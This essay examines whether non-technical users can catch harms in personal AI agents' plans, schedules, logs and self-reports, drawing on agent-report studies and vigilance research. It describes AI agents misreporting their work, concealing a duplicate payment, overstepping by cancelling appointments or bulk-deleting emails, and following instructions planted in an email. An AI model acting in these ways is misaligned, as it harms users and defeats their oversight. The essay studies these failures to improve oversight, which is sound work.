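# Can ordinary users catch harmful plans in their personal agents' records?

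## What a personal agent shows its user, and what catching a harm requires

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, files and devices. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but a personal agent can also pay for it with a saved card, put it in the calendar and email the arrival time to a friend. Two of the largest technology companies, Meta and OpenAI, brought such products to consumers in September 2026. Meta's Muse can order groceries or call customer service for its user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI's dots, announced on September 29, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Since December 2, US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus have also been able to complete purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet, which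 asks for their approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

A chatbot's error often stays text on a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same error in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. Agent makers address this risk partly by keeping users informed so that they can review the agent's work and step in. This protects people only if someone without technical training can find a harm in the agent's records in time to prevent or limit it.

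### Four records of one trip

Suppose Maria asks her agent to get her to a friend's wedding in Lisbon. She wants a flight that costs under 300 euros and arrives on Friday 11 June, and she wants the agent to tell Tom, who will collect her from the airport, when it lands. The agent can read and send her email, see her calendar and use her card. She may receive up to four records of the job.

- The **plan** is the list of steps the agent says it will take, written before it acts: compare flights, book the cheapest that lands by Friday evening, email Tom.
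- The **schedule** holds tasks that will run later or repeatedly without a new request, such as a fare check every morning at eight, or online check-in the day before departure.
- The **action log** is the record of actions actually executed. The software around the model keeps it; the model does not compose it. Maria's might have a line for each page the agent opened, one for a charge of 284 euros and one for the message to Tom.
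- The **self-report** is the agent's own written summary: the flight is booked, Tom knows, have a lovely time.

A trace is everything the user can see about the task, including any running commentary and screenshots.

The model writes the plan and the self-report, so both are the agent's account of itself, and self-reports are often incomplete. The action log comes from software that records each action as it runs, which makes it better evidence, though it is usually harder to read. Some agents work through mouse clicks and keystrokes, while others send commands straight to a service. Chen and colleagues note that commands are often easier to audit, and that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. In a log of clicks, the one that pays the airline may look much like the one that closes a cookie banner.

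Even all four records leave out things a worried user would want. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that users extend with add-ons called skills. The participants wanted to know afterwards what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why. Peng and Li turned these requests into five kinds of information: a timeline of the task, the files and accounts the agent touched, the history of permissions, the origin of each action, and side effects that persist after the task ends. A decent action log supplies the timeline and much of the information about files and accounts. The origin of an action, such as whether Maria asked for it or something in an email prompted it, is harder to recover from any of the four records.

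### What dots and Muse display

A dot, OpenAI's personal agent, runs inside ChatGPT and keeps working between conversations, using its own cloud computer and browser. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can suggest or complete next steps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's help page, *Getting started with your dot*, users can choose what the dot does on its own, review its work, and pause it at any time.

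A user can review a dot's work in two places. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), an account of several days with one, shows a "Recent Activity" list of what the dot had been doing. Everything else is in a single conversation, which gets long if the user works with the dot all day. ChatGPT's search does not cover that conversation, so the user has to scroll back to find something from the morning. The user also cannot tell from the heading "Recent Activity" whether software logged the entries or the model wrote them, which matters for checking.

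ChatGPT shows schedules more clearly, in a Scheduled tab that OpenAI compares to an inbox. There the user can see which tasks are active, which are paused and when each will run next. Opening a task shows its latest result and run history, and the user can edit, pause or delete it there. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an event such as an incoming message can also start a task. The user cannot look up when such a task will run next, and if a message starts it, the sender decides the timing.

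Approvals differ a lot in how much they cover. In an OpenAI example quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), the user approved a single action. A dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Approving a website login covers a longer period. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. During that time, other rules govern what the dot does on the site. These include Custom Rules, where users set their own preferences, and a separate check before the dot acts, both described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

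Muse also returns to its user when a decision needs approval. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU* (2026) separates three choices that a new user could easily confuse: what Muse may read in a connected account, whether Meta may use the conversations to improve its models, and whether a particular email or purchase goes ahead. Only the third shows the user a specific action, so someone who has carefully set the first two has not yet checked anything Muse does.

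### Where the harm comes from

Harm can reach Maria in four ways, and they differ in what they leave behind for her to find.

The agent may make a mistake, such as booking a seat for Sunday 11 July instead of Friday 11 June. It has no reason to hide the date, so the error usually shows in the log and the calendar entry, and quite likely in the agent's own report. But a user who doesn't have the correct date in mind can't tell the wrong booking from a right one.

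Overreach is an action outside what the user's request authorised, even if the agent meant it to help. Maria has a dentist's appointment that Friday afternoon, so the agent cancels it by email. The log will record the email, and the self-report may well mention the cancellation as a favour. Maria can easily see the cancellation, but she also has to decide whether she had authorised it. Proactive agents make that decision harder. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots "find ways to help before you ask", such as by spotting a price drop on a television and starting a refund request once the user approves. When the agent starts the job itself, the user has no request to compare the action with, only any standing permissions they gave earlier.

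An outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an email that seems to come from Maria's hotel could contain a line, invisible to her, telling any AI system to forward her passport scan to an address for "verification". This works because, as Chen and colleagues describe, an agent takes in its user's wishes and an attacker's text through the same stream of observations. Xcelcor reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the company's protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. OpenAI also limits a dot to read-only tools while it looks for ways to help in the background. Such a limit stops an agent from sending the scan at that moment, but not from reading the bad email.

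Planted instructions do tend to leave a sign, here a message to an unfamiliar address, but the sign and its cause are in different places. Chen and colleagues distinguish more generally between where a failure becomes visible and where the condition that enabled it arose. Maria may therefore delete the odd message but leave the hotel's email in her inbox, where the agent can read it again.

The last source is deliberate concealment, in which the agent does something its user would object to and shapes its plan or self-report so that the user does not find out. For example, the agent might pay for the flight twice, report one payment and archive the airline's second receipt. The self-report is then useless as a check, and a glance at Maria's inbox won't reveal the second payment either. The action log should show both the second charge and the archiving, provided that the agent cannot edit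 the log. The charge will also be on her bank statement, which the agent does not control. To Maria, an agent that hid a payment looks the same as one that merely wrote a sloppy summary. In both cases, the evidence is a mismatch between the summary and some record the agent did not write.

These categories overlap in real cases. The hidden text in the hotel's email could easily add that the agent should not mention the passport.

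### Five conditions for a catch

For Maria to catch any of this, five things have to happen in order. The harm has to appear in a record she can see. She then has to open that record, notice the item among the others, recognise it as harmful, and do so in time to stop or undo it.

The chance of a catch is the product of the five probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(catch) = P(appears) × P(opens, if it appears) × P(notices, if she opens) × P(recognises, if she notices) × P(stops or undoes, if she recognises)

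Suppose, purely for illustration, that a harm appears in the record 80% of the time and the user opens the record in 30% of those cases. Of the cases remaining at each step, the user notices the item in 40%, recognises the harm in 70% and can still do something about it in 50%. The user would then catch about 3.4% of harms (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0336), or about one in 30, even though none of the five figures is absurdly low.

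The same figures give a sense of where improvement pays. The table changes one condition at a time and leaves the other four alone.

| Condition | Illustrative value | Chance of a catch if this rises by 10 points | Chance of a catch if this becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears in the record | 0.8 | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| User opens the record | 0.3 | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| User notices the item | 0.4 | 4.2% | 8.4% |
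| User recognises it as harmful | 0.7 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| User can still stop or undo it | 0.5 | 4.0% | 6.7% |

Getting people to open the record helps most, because that step has the lowest probability and so can increase by the largest factor. Doubling any of the five probabilities would double the chance of a catch, but a probability of 0.8 can't double because it can't exceed 1. Still, on these figures, a user who opens the record every time catches only about one harm in nine. To reach even a 50% chance of a catch, the five probabilities would have to average roughly 0.87.

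The chance of noticing a harm in the formula is conditional on opening the record, so it can change when more users open it. Suppose the maker adds alerts that double the share of users who open the record, from 0.3 to 0.6. If nothing else changed, the chance of a catch would double to 6.7%. But people who open the record only because of an alert are probably less careful readers than those who open it unprompted. If the chance of noticing falls from 0.4 to 0.25 as a result, the chance of a catch is 4.2%, and most of the gain is lost.

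The five numbers also depend on the source of the harm. The first condition is close to certain for a plain mistake, but its probability may be close to zero when the harm is concealed and the user reads only the self-report. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 lowers the chance of a catch to about 0.2%, however well designed the summary screen is. The last condition varies at least as much. Maria can often delete a scheduled task before it first runs, so the schedule is especially useful to read. A flight may be refundable for a day, but a passport scan sent to a stranger can't be recovered, and pausing the agent then only prevents the next harm. A confirmation prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny a specific action before it runs, addresses both the opening and timing conditions.

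### Catch rate and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a person or system detects or blocks. In experiments, the rate depends on which of these counts as a catch. The illustrative user above has a catch rate of 6.7% if recognising a harm is enough, but 3.4% if the harm also has to be stopped or reversed.

A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a user who refused every action would catch every harm but get no use from the agent. A false alarm is a harmless action that someone flags or blocks as harmful. For example, Maria sees a charge from a company she has never heard of and cancels it, then loses her hotel room because the company was the hotel's payment processor.

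When harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real catches, even if the checker has a good catch rate and a modest-sounding error rate. If 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a checker (human or machine) that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about 50 false alarms. Only around 7% of its flags will point to a real harm, so anyone who has to look into all 54 will reasonably learn to expect a false alarm.

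### Who counts as an ordinary user

An ordinary user here is someone who uses a personal agent for their own affairs and has no training in programming, computer security or AI. The definition doesn't depend on intelligence or education. An accountant who has never written code may be better than most engineers at spotting a duplicate payment, and Maria knows better than anyone which Friday she meant. But ordinary users lack the background to read a technical entry and know what it permits. They also may not have set up the agent themselves. Peng and Li found that people often came to OpenClaw through friends, tutorials or paid installers, and because they feared falling behind.

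Many of the available studies of people overseeing agents tested programmers or employees of technology companies. Their results need some adjustment before they apply to Maria, and the adjustment probably differs by condition. Programmers should be better at recognising a dangerous command and may be more willing to open a log. Their advantage is much less clear in noticing one bad line in a long list of good ones, which depends more on attention than knowledge.

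Technical experience may help less than expected, even with recognizing a harm. Peng and Li interviewed non-technical users, technical users and experts who deploy these systems. People in all three groups could often name security or privacy as a concern, but struggled to explain what a skill could do, what an agent could access, or what might remain on the computer after they removed it.

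## What plans, logs and self-reports leave out

Whether a harm appears in a record depends on how the record is made. The model writes the plan as prose or, if the product has a task list, fills that in. It usually has the task's history available when it writes the self-report, but it has to select from that history and condense it, and it can do both badly.

The software around the model writes the log, rather than the model itself. To pay an airline, for example, the model has to issue a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The software carries out the request and records the tool, the target and the time, whether or not the model would have reported the action. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's own account with the log.

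### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made that comparison for coding agents, which write and change software. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions recorded by developers at work on their own projects. It held 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that the report never refers to:

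Omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence of plan and log ÷ number of planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of steps that occurs in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Divergence is 0 if the agent took every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it took none.

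Suppose Maria's agent plans four steps: compare fares, check her calendar, pay for the flight and email Tom. It then takes ten actions and reports, "I checked your calendar, booked the cheapest flight that lands on Friday and told Tom when to expect you."

| Logged action | In the plan? | In the self-report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare fares on a travel site | Yes | No |
| 2. Open the airline's booking page | No | No |
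| 3. Pay 284 euros for the flight | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Save Maria's card on the airline's site | No | No |
| 5. Read Maria's calendar | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Email the dentist to cancel Friday's appointment | No | No |
| 7. Email Tom the arrival time | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Archive the dentist's reply | No | No |
| 9. Open an email from the hotel | No | No |
| 10. Schedule a fare check for 8:00 every day | No | No |

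The report mentions three of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Every sentence in it is true, but Maria still doesn't learn about the saved card, the dentist or the daily task. The agent took all four planned steps but paid before it looked at the calendar. The longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log has three steps (fares, payment, Tom), so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

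The coding agents left out more than Maria's. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, self-reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model the report alone and asked it to reconstruct which kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented actions, so a reader could recover little of the log from the report. Plans were a somewhat better guide. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had announced.

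The scoring behind the omission figure matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as mentioning only one. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if all four were accurate, the report would be scored as mentioning only 7% of the actions, so the omission figure mostly reflects how short reports are. Scores on the reconstruction test, which doesn't depend on this matching, were also low. This suggests that reports do leave out a lot, though much of it is probably routine file reading that nobody needs to hear about.

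The omission rate was also only about 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat a sketchy summary as a warning or a fuller one as reassurance.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

A third measure tests whether a report is closer to the plan than to what happened. It is the share of the report's claims that fit the order of the plan, minus the share that fit the order of the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan. Maria's agent reported on the calendar, then the booking, then Tom. All three claims fit the order of the plan, but only two fit the order of the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Maria would wrongly believe that the agent checked her calendar before it spent her money.

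In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, reports did not generally lean toward the plan. The median score was zero, and 38.7% of the scores were positive. But reports leaned more toward the plan the further agents departed from it. This correlation was about 0.55, and it hardly weakened when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records. Reports were closer to the log when agents kept to their plans, but closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

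This makes checking a report against the plan less useful. The model wrote both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, and it is least informative in sessions where the agent changed course. We can't tell from the data why the drift occurs. It might come from training that favours coherent stories, or from summaries that use the plan as an outline, and neither would involve any intent to mislead.

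The measures are also coarse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared six broad kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and ignored which file or account each one touched. In similarly broad categories, Maria's plan becomes "read, read, pay, send". Her log contains that series in order, because opening the airline's page counts as a read and takes the place of reading the calendar, so her divergence falls from 0.25 to 0. The study must have missed some real departures from plans in the same way.

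A larger limit is that all the sessions involve coding, and 82.9% come from one product, Claude Code. Coding agents read many files. An agent that books a flight may take far fewer actions, and its summary could easily cover a larger share of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of data on other kinds of agent, but one recorded screen taps but nothing the agent wrote, and they did not process the other in time.

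### Reports that claim too much

A report can also contain false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich estimated that 35.3% of claims had no support in the log, but that figure can't be relied on. A model judged many of the claims, and when the researchers coded 99 of them by hand, they agreed with it only 56% of the time, not far above chance. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coders marked 36%.

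Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a firmer number because people did the annotation. One researcher compared 435 reports with records of the work they described, and a second verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so some of these claims may still have been true. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all sessions.

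Yang and colleagues describe few cases of invented work. They separately classified 339 claims from cases in which an agent backed down after a user challenged it, and 69% of these claims overstated what real work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another announced that a new version was running and healthy, but it had relied on a health check of the old version. The equivalent for Maria would be an agent that emails Tom at an address he no longer uses and reports that he knows. The log would show that the agent sent Tom a real message at the right time.

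Misreporting is also common in developers' complaints about coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of these misreporting episodes, it had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

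Problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that involved misreporting rose. That share could have risen without agents becoming less honest, if other problems declined faster. Tang and colleagues also found no statistically significant rise within either agents inside a code editor or agents run from a command line, so part of the overall rise may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting makes up a larger share of problems.

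Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. The 91% figure partly follows from the method, since an episode enters the data only if a developer complained, so it does not prove that users are the ones who catch errors. A false report that everyone believed would not be in the data. The studies also overlap. Yang and colleagues drew all their sessions from SWE-chat, and Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of theirs from it, so their results do not independently confirm those from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

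### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Many agents show some of their reasoning as they work, but this can also leave out what influenced them. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

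In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time. Young used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the test's setup. The gap between the models' reasoning and their answers matters more for ordinary users. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user, so someone who reads only the answers would miss many of these acknowledgements.

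How fully a model's written reasoning records an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a person's leanings, taken from profiles, emails, Slack messages, notes and browsing history. Sometimes the clue was in the user's message, and sometimes the same words arrived through a tool, as when an agent opens an inbox. When an answer followed the clue, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the clue had come through a tool. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably remove this difference. The clues concerned matters such as political views, so the result may not carry over to instructions planted by an attacker. It still matters for personal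 agents, because they get most of their material through tools.

Stated reasoning can still indicate what a model will do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state each decision before acting on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from free text, had put Haiku's rate at 26%, so some reports of unfaithful reasoning may be partly measurement error. The weakness was in the step from reasoning to decision. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the decision contradicted a rule it had just restated correctly. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) also reports a link between reasoning and action in small Qwen models. When researchers supplied reasoning that disagreed with the task history, the next action tended to follow the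 reasoning.

A stated next step is decent evidence of what an agent is about to do, and weaker evidence of why. Reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, according to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A harm that takes several steps to work out should therefore show up more clearly in the reasoning than a small nudge towards one hotel over another. However, based on experiments at OpenAI, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Users may not see the full reasoning even today. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

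### What a complete log can still hide

Even if Maria ignores everything the agent wrote and reads a log with no gaps, she can miss a harm that no single line shows. Suppose the agent creates a note called "Lisbon trip" and copies her passport number into it for check-in. A week later, it shares the note with the other wedding guests so that they can see her flight times. Each step has a sensible purpose, but together they reveal her passport number to the guests. To notice this from the log, Maria would have to connect entries made a week apart.

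Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people usually authorise tasks, software checks individual operations, and the damage shows up in the outcome. A user could approve 47 operations in a row without seeing where they lead. One of Huang's cases fits this pattern well. A researcher at Meta asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and it began deleting them in bulk. In the log, one deletion looks like part of the job, and only the number of deletions and the missing permission reveal the problem. Another case, involving an agent made by the company Replit, fits less well. The agent deleted 1,206 records about executives from a customer's database, then made up about 4,000 user records. Huang treats the steps as individually plausible, but a log line recording the deletion of 1,206 records ought to alarm almost anyone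 who reads and understands it.

Logs are also hard to understand because they use the names that programmers gave to tools, which describe operations rather than consequences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give an example in which the agent reported that all tests had passed, although the commands in its log only searched the text of the test files and never ran a test. In another session, the agent reported uploading its changes, but the log ended with two commands that only display what has changed. A programmer would see the problem in seconds. To anyone else, `git status` looks as much like an upload as `git push` does. Similarly, "update event" in a calendar log might mean either moving a dentist's appointment by ten minutes or cancelling it.

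Schedules are even harder to read because the actions haven't happened yet. There seems to be little direct research on them, so the case rests mostly on how they work. Line 10 of Maria's log would probably appear in her list of scheduled tasks as something like "Check Lisbon fares, daily, 8:00". She already has a ticket. The entry gives a time and a topic, but not whether the agent will tell her if the fare drops to 190 euros or cancel her booking, pay the fee and buy the cheaper seat. That depends on the full instruction behind the entry, what the agent finds that morning and which accounts it can use by then, including an airline site that now holds her card.

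The limits Maria set in conversation may also be lost by then. The researcher at Meta had told OpenClaw not to act until she said so, but according to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction during a single job. In a task that runs every morning for months, a spoken limit has many more chances to be lost, and the schedule entry would look the same afterwards. A run history helps only after the first run, which is too late if that run cancels the flight.

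### When a short summary is enough

However, a summary that mentioned all 59 actions would be another log, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich themselves say reports are inevitably shorter. People routinely rely on selective summaries from accountants and doctors. A summary needs to include the items that would change the reader's mind, and omission can't measure whether it does because it gives every action the same weight. If Maria's agent had written "I booked the flight, cancelled your dentist's appointment and set up a daily fare check", omission would still be 0.7, but she would have learned two of the three things she needed to know.

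Good selection even seems feasible. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 coding actions, about one in 310, matched a pattern for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a whole folder. Items that rare should fit easily within four claims. Yang and colleagues recommend that readers concentrate on the claims that a decision depends on. Maria, for example, could skip the fare comparison and check the date on the ticket.

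But the model chooses what to tell her, and its judgement is least useful for the harms she most needs to hear about. An agent that cancels an appointment as a favour may not report the cancellation because it doesn't classify it as a problem. An agent that is concealing something will leave it out on purpose. Interfaces that link each claim to the logged action behind it help with false claims, but they provide no links to actions the agent leaves out.

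Software could instead make part of the selection with a fixed rule that always lists payments, saved cards, messages to other people, deletions, new permissions and new scheduled tasks. The rule would pick out five of the ten lines in Maria's log, including the saved card, the dentist and the daily fare check. It would help less with the passport number. It would list "Shared 'Lisbon trip' with 60 guests", but Maria would probably think sharing the trip was a nice idea. Connecting that line with one from the week before takes a reader who keeps the whole log in mind, which is the argument for giving the job to an automated checker.

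## Why people miss rare events when they keep watch

Many harms fit on one line of a log, such as a second charge of 284 euros from an airline, but Maria still has to notice that line among dozens of harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, first for radar operators and later for radiologists and airport screeners, and have found two main ways people fail at it. In the vigilance decrement, people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. In the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started and can take as long as they like. Which effect applies to Maria depends on whether she reads a log or watches the agent work.

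### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals on long watches. Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report each time it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times every half hour, or about once in every 150 movements. According to a National Academies report, accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour and then declined more gradually.

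Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one experiment, detection fell from around 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a discouraging result for products that rely on a line such as "Please review carefully".

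### Seeing less or reporting less

Detection can fall because observers have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they are as good at it as before but want more evidence before they report anything. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. Signal detection theory distinguishes them by also counting false alarms.

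The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more than non-signals on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

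Suppose Maria starts the evening by flagging 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later, she flags only 50% of the harmful ones. If her false alarm rate has dropped to 2.3%, her d′ is 0 − (−2), still 2. She can tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but her threshold for flagging has risen by one standard deviation. If her false alarm rate is still 16%, her d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1, so she has lost half her sensitivity. She catches the same share of harmful actions in both cases, but the remedies differ. A good reason to be suspicious might lower her threshold if it is too strict, while lost sensitivity calls for rest or a clearer display.

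### Why detection falls over time

One explanation is that sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource, so people actually get worse at telling targets from non-targets over time. The main support is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and co-authors, which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the session in the vast majority of conditions, with a mean effect size of 0.73, and it fell further in more demanding tasks. Some evidence also comes from jumping spiders, which detected 57% of targets in the first four minutes of a watch lasting about twelve minutes and 40% in the last four. A follow-up experiment found that caffeine reduced the decline. That points to a physiological cause, though it fits ordinary tiredness as well as it fits a depleted resource.

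In 2016, Thomson and co-authors argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their catch rate falls but their false alarm rate barely can, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, drops even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they had people pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for the second, some named animals without four legs, which are easier to report by mistake. When Thomson and co-authors compared the second group's responses to four-legged animals and other animals, people still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance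 task.

A second explanation is boredom and mind-wandering. People look away or think about something else, and while they do, they report nothing. These lapses of attention reduce both catches and false alarms, so they are easily mistaken for a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried to separate lapses from the other two by varying the strength of the signal, since a person whose mind is elsewhere will miss even a strong one. They found evidence for all three. But when Román-Caballero and co-authors applied the same method to a large existing dataset a year later, they found evidence for lapses of attention instead of lower sensitivity.

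The third explanation is that observers begin by expecting more signals than actually come, then cut back their reports to match. This is a reasonable adjustment, because when signals are rarer than expected, a doubtful one is more likely to be nothing and should require more evidence. In 1978, Craig found strong support for this pattern in 30 published studies. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes a more recent version of the argument, in which motivation and effort drive the shift. However, a rational adjustment doesn't easily explain why a telephone call helps, because the observer learns nothing from the call about how many signals to expect.

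Over decades of experiments, researchers have found a stricter threshold more consistently than either of the other two possible changes. Loss of sensitivity depends much more on the task and on how researchers measure it. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case and that several causes often act together.

### When targets are rare

In Mackworth's task, each signal disappeared after a moment. Airport screeners and radiologists have an easier job in one respect, because the image stays on the screen until they choose to move on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used a simulated baggage search to test whether people would still have trouble with rare targets under these conditions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate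 rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter threshold for reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

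According to a leading account of the effect, people need more evidence to call something a target when targets are rare, and they give up searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the second part. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. On this account, Maria would skim the log faster and be more likely to dismiss an odd entry when she did see one.

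Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's radiologists. They spread the images over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

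The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter threshold may not account for the whole difference between the settings. Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no other patients waiting.

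Some targets appear much less than 1% of the time. In Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of prohibited item, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found only 27% of those items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew these results from millions of searches. Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of item appears, as well as how often any prohibited item does. Maria may see an unwanted email every few months and get reasonably good at spotting one, yet overlook the only time her agent ever forwards her passport.

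### What helps people find rare targets

Trying harder seems to do little. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this behaviour, and that telling yourself the search is important won't fix it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection of rare targets improved only when they added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This change also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

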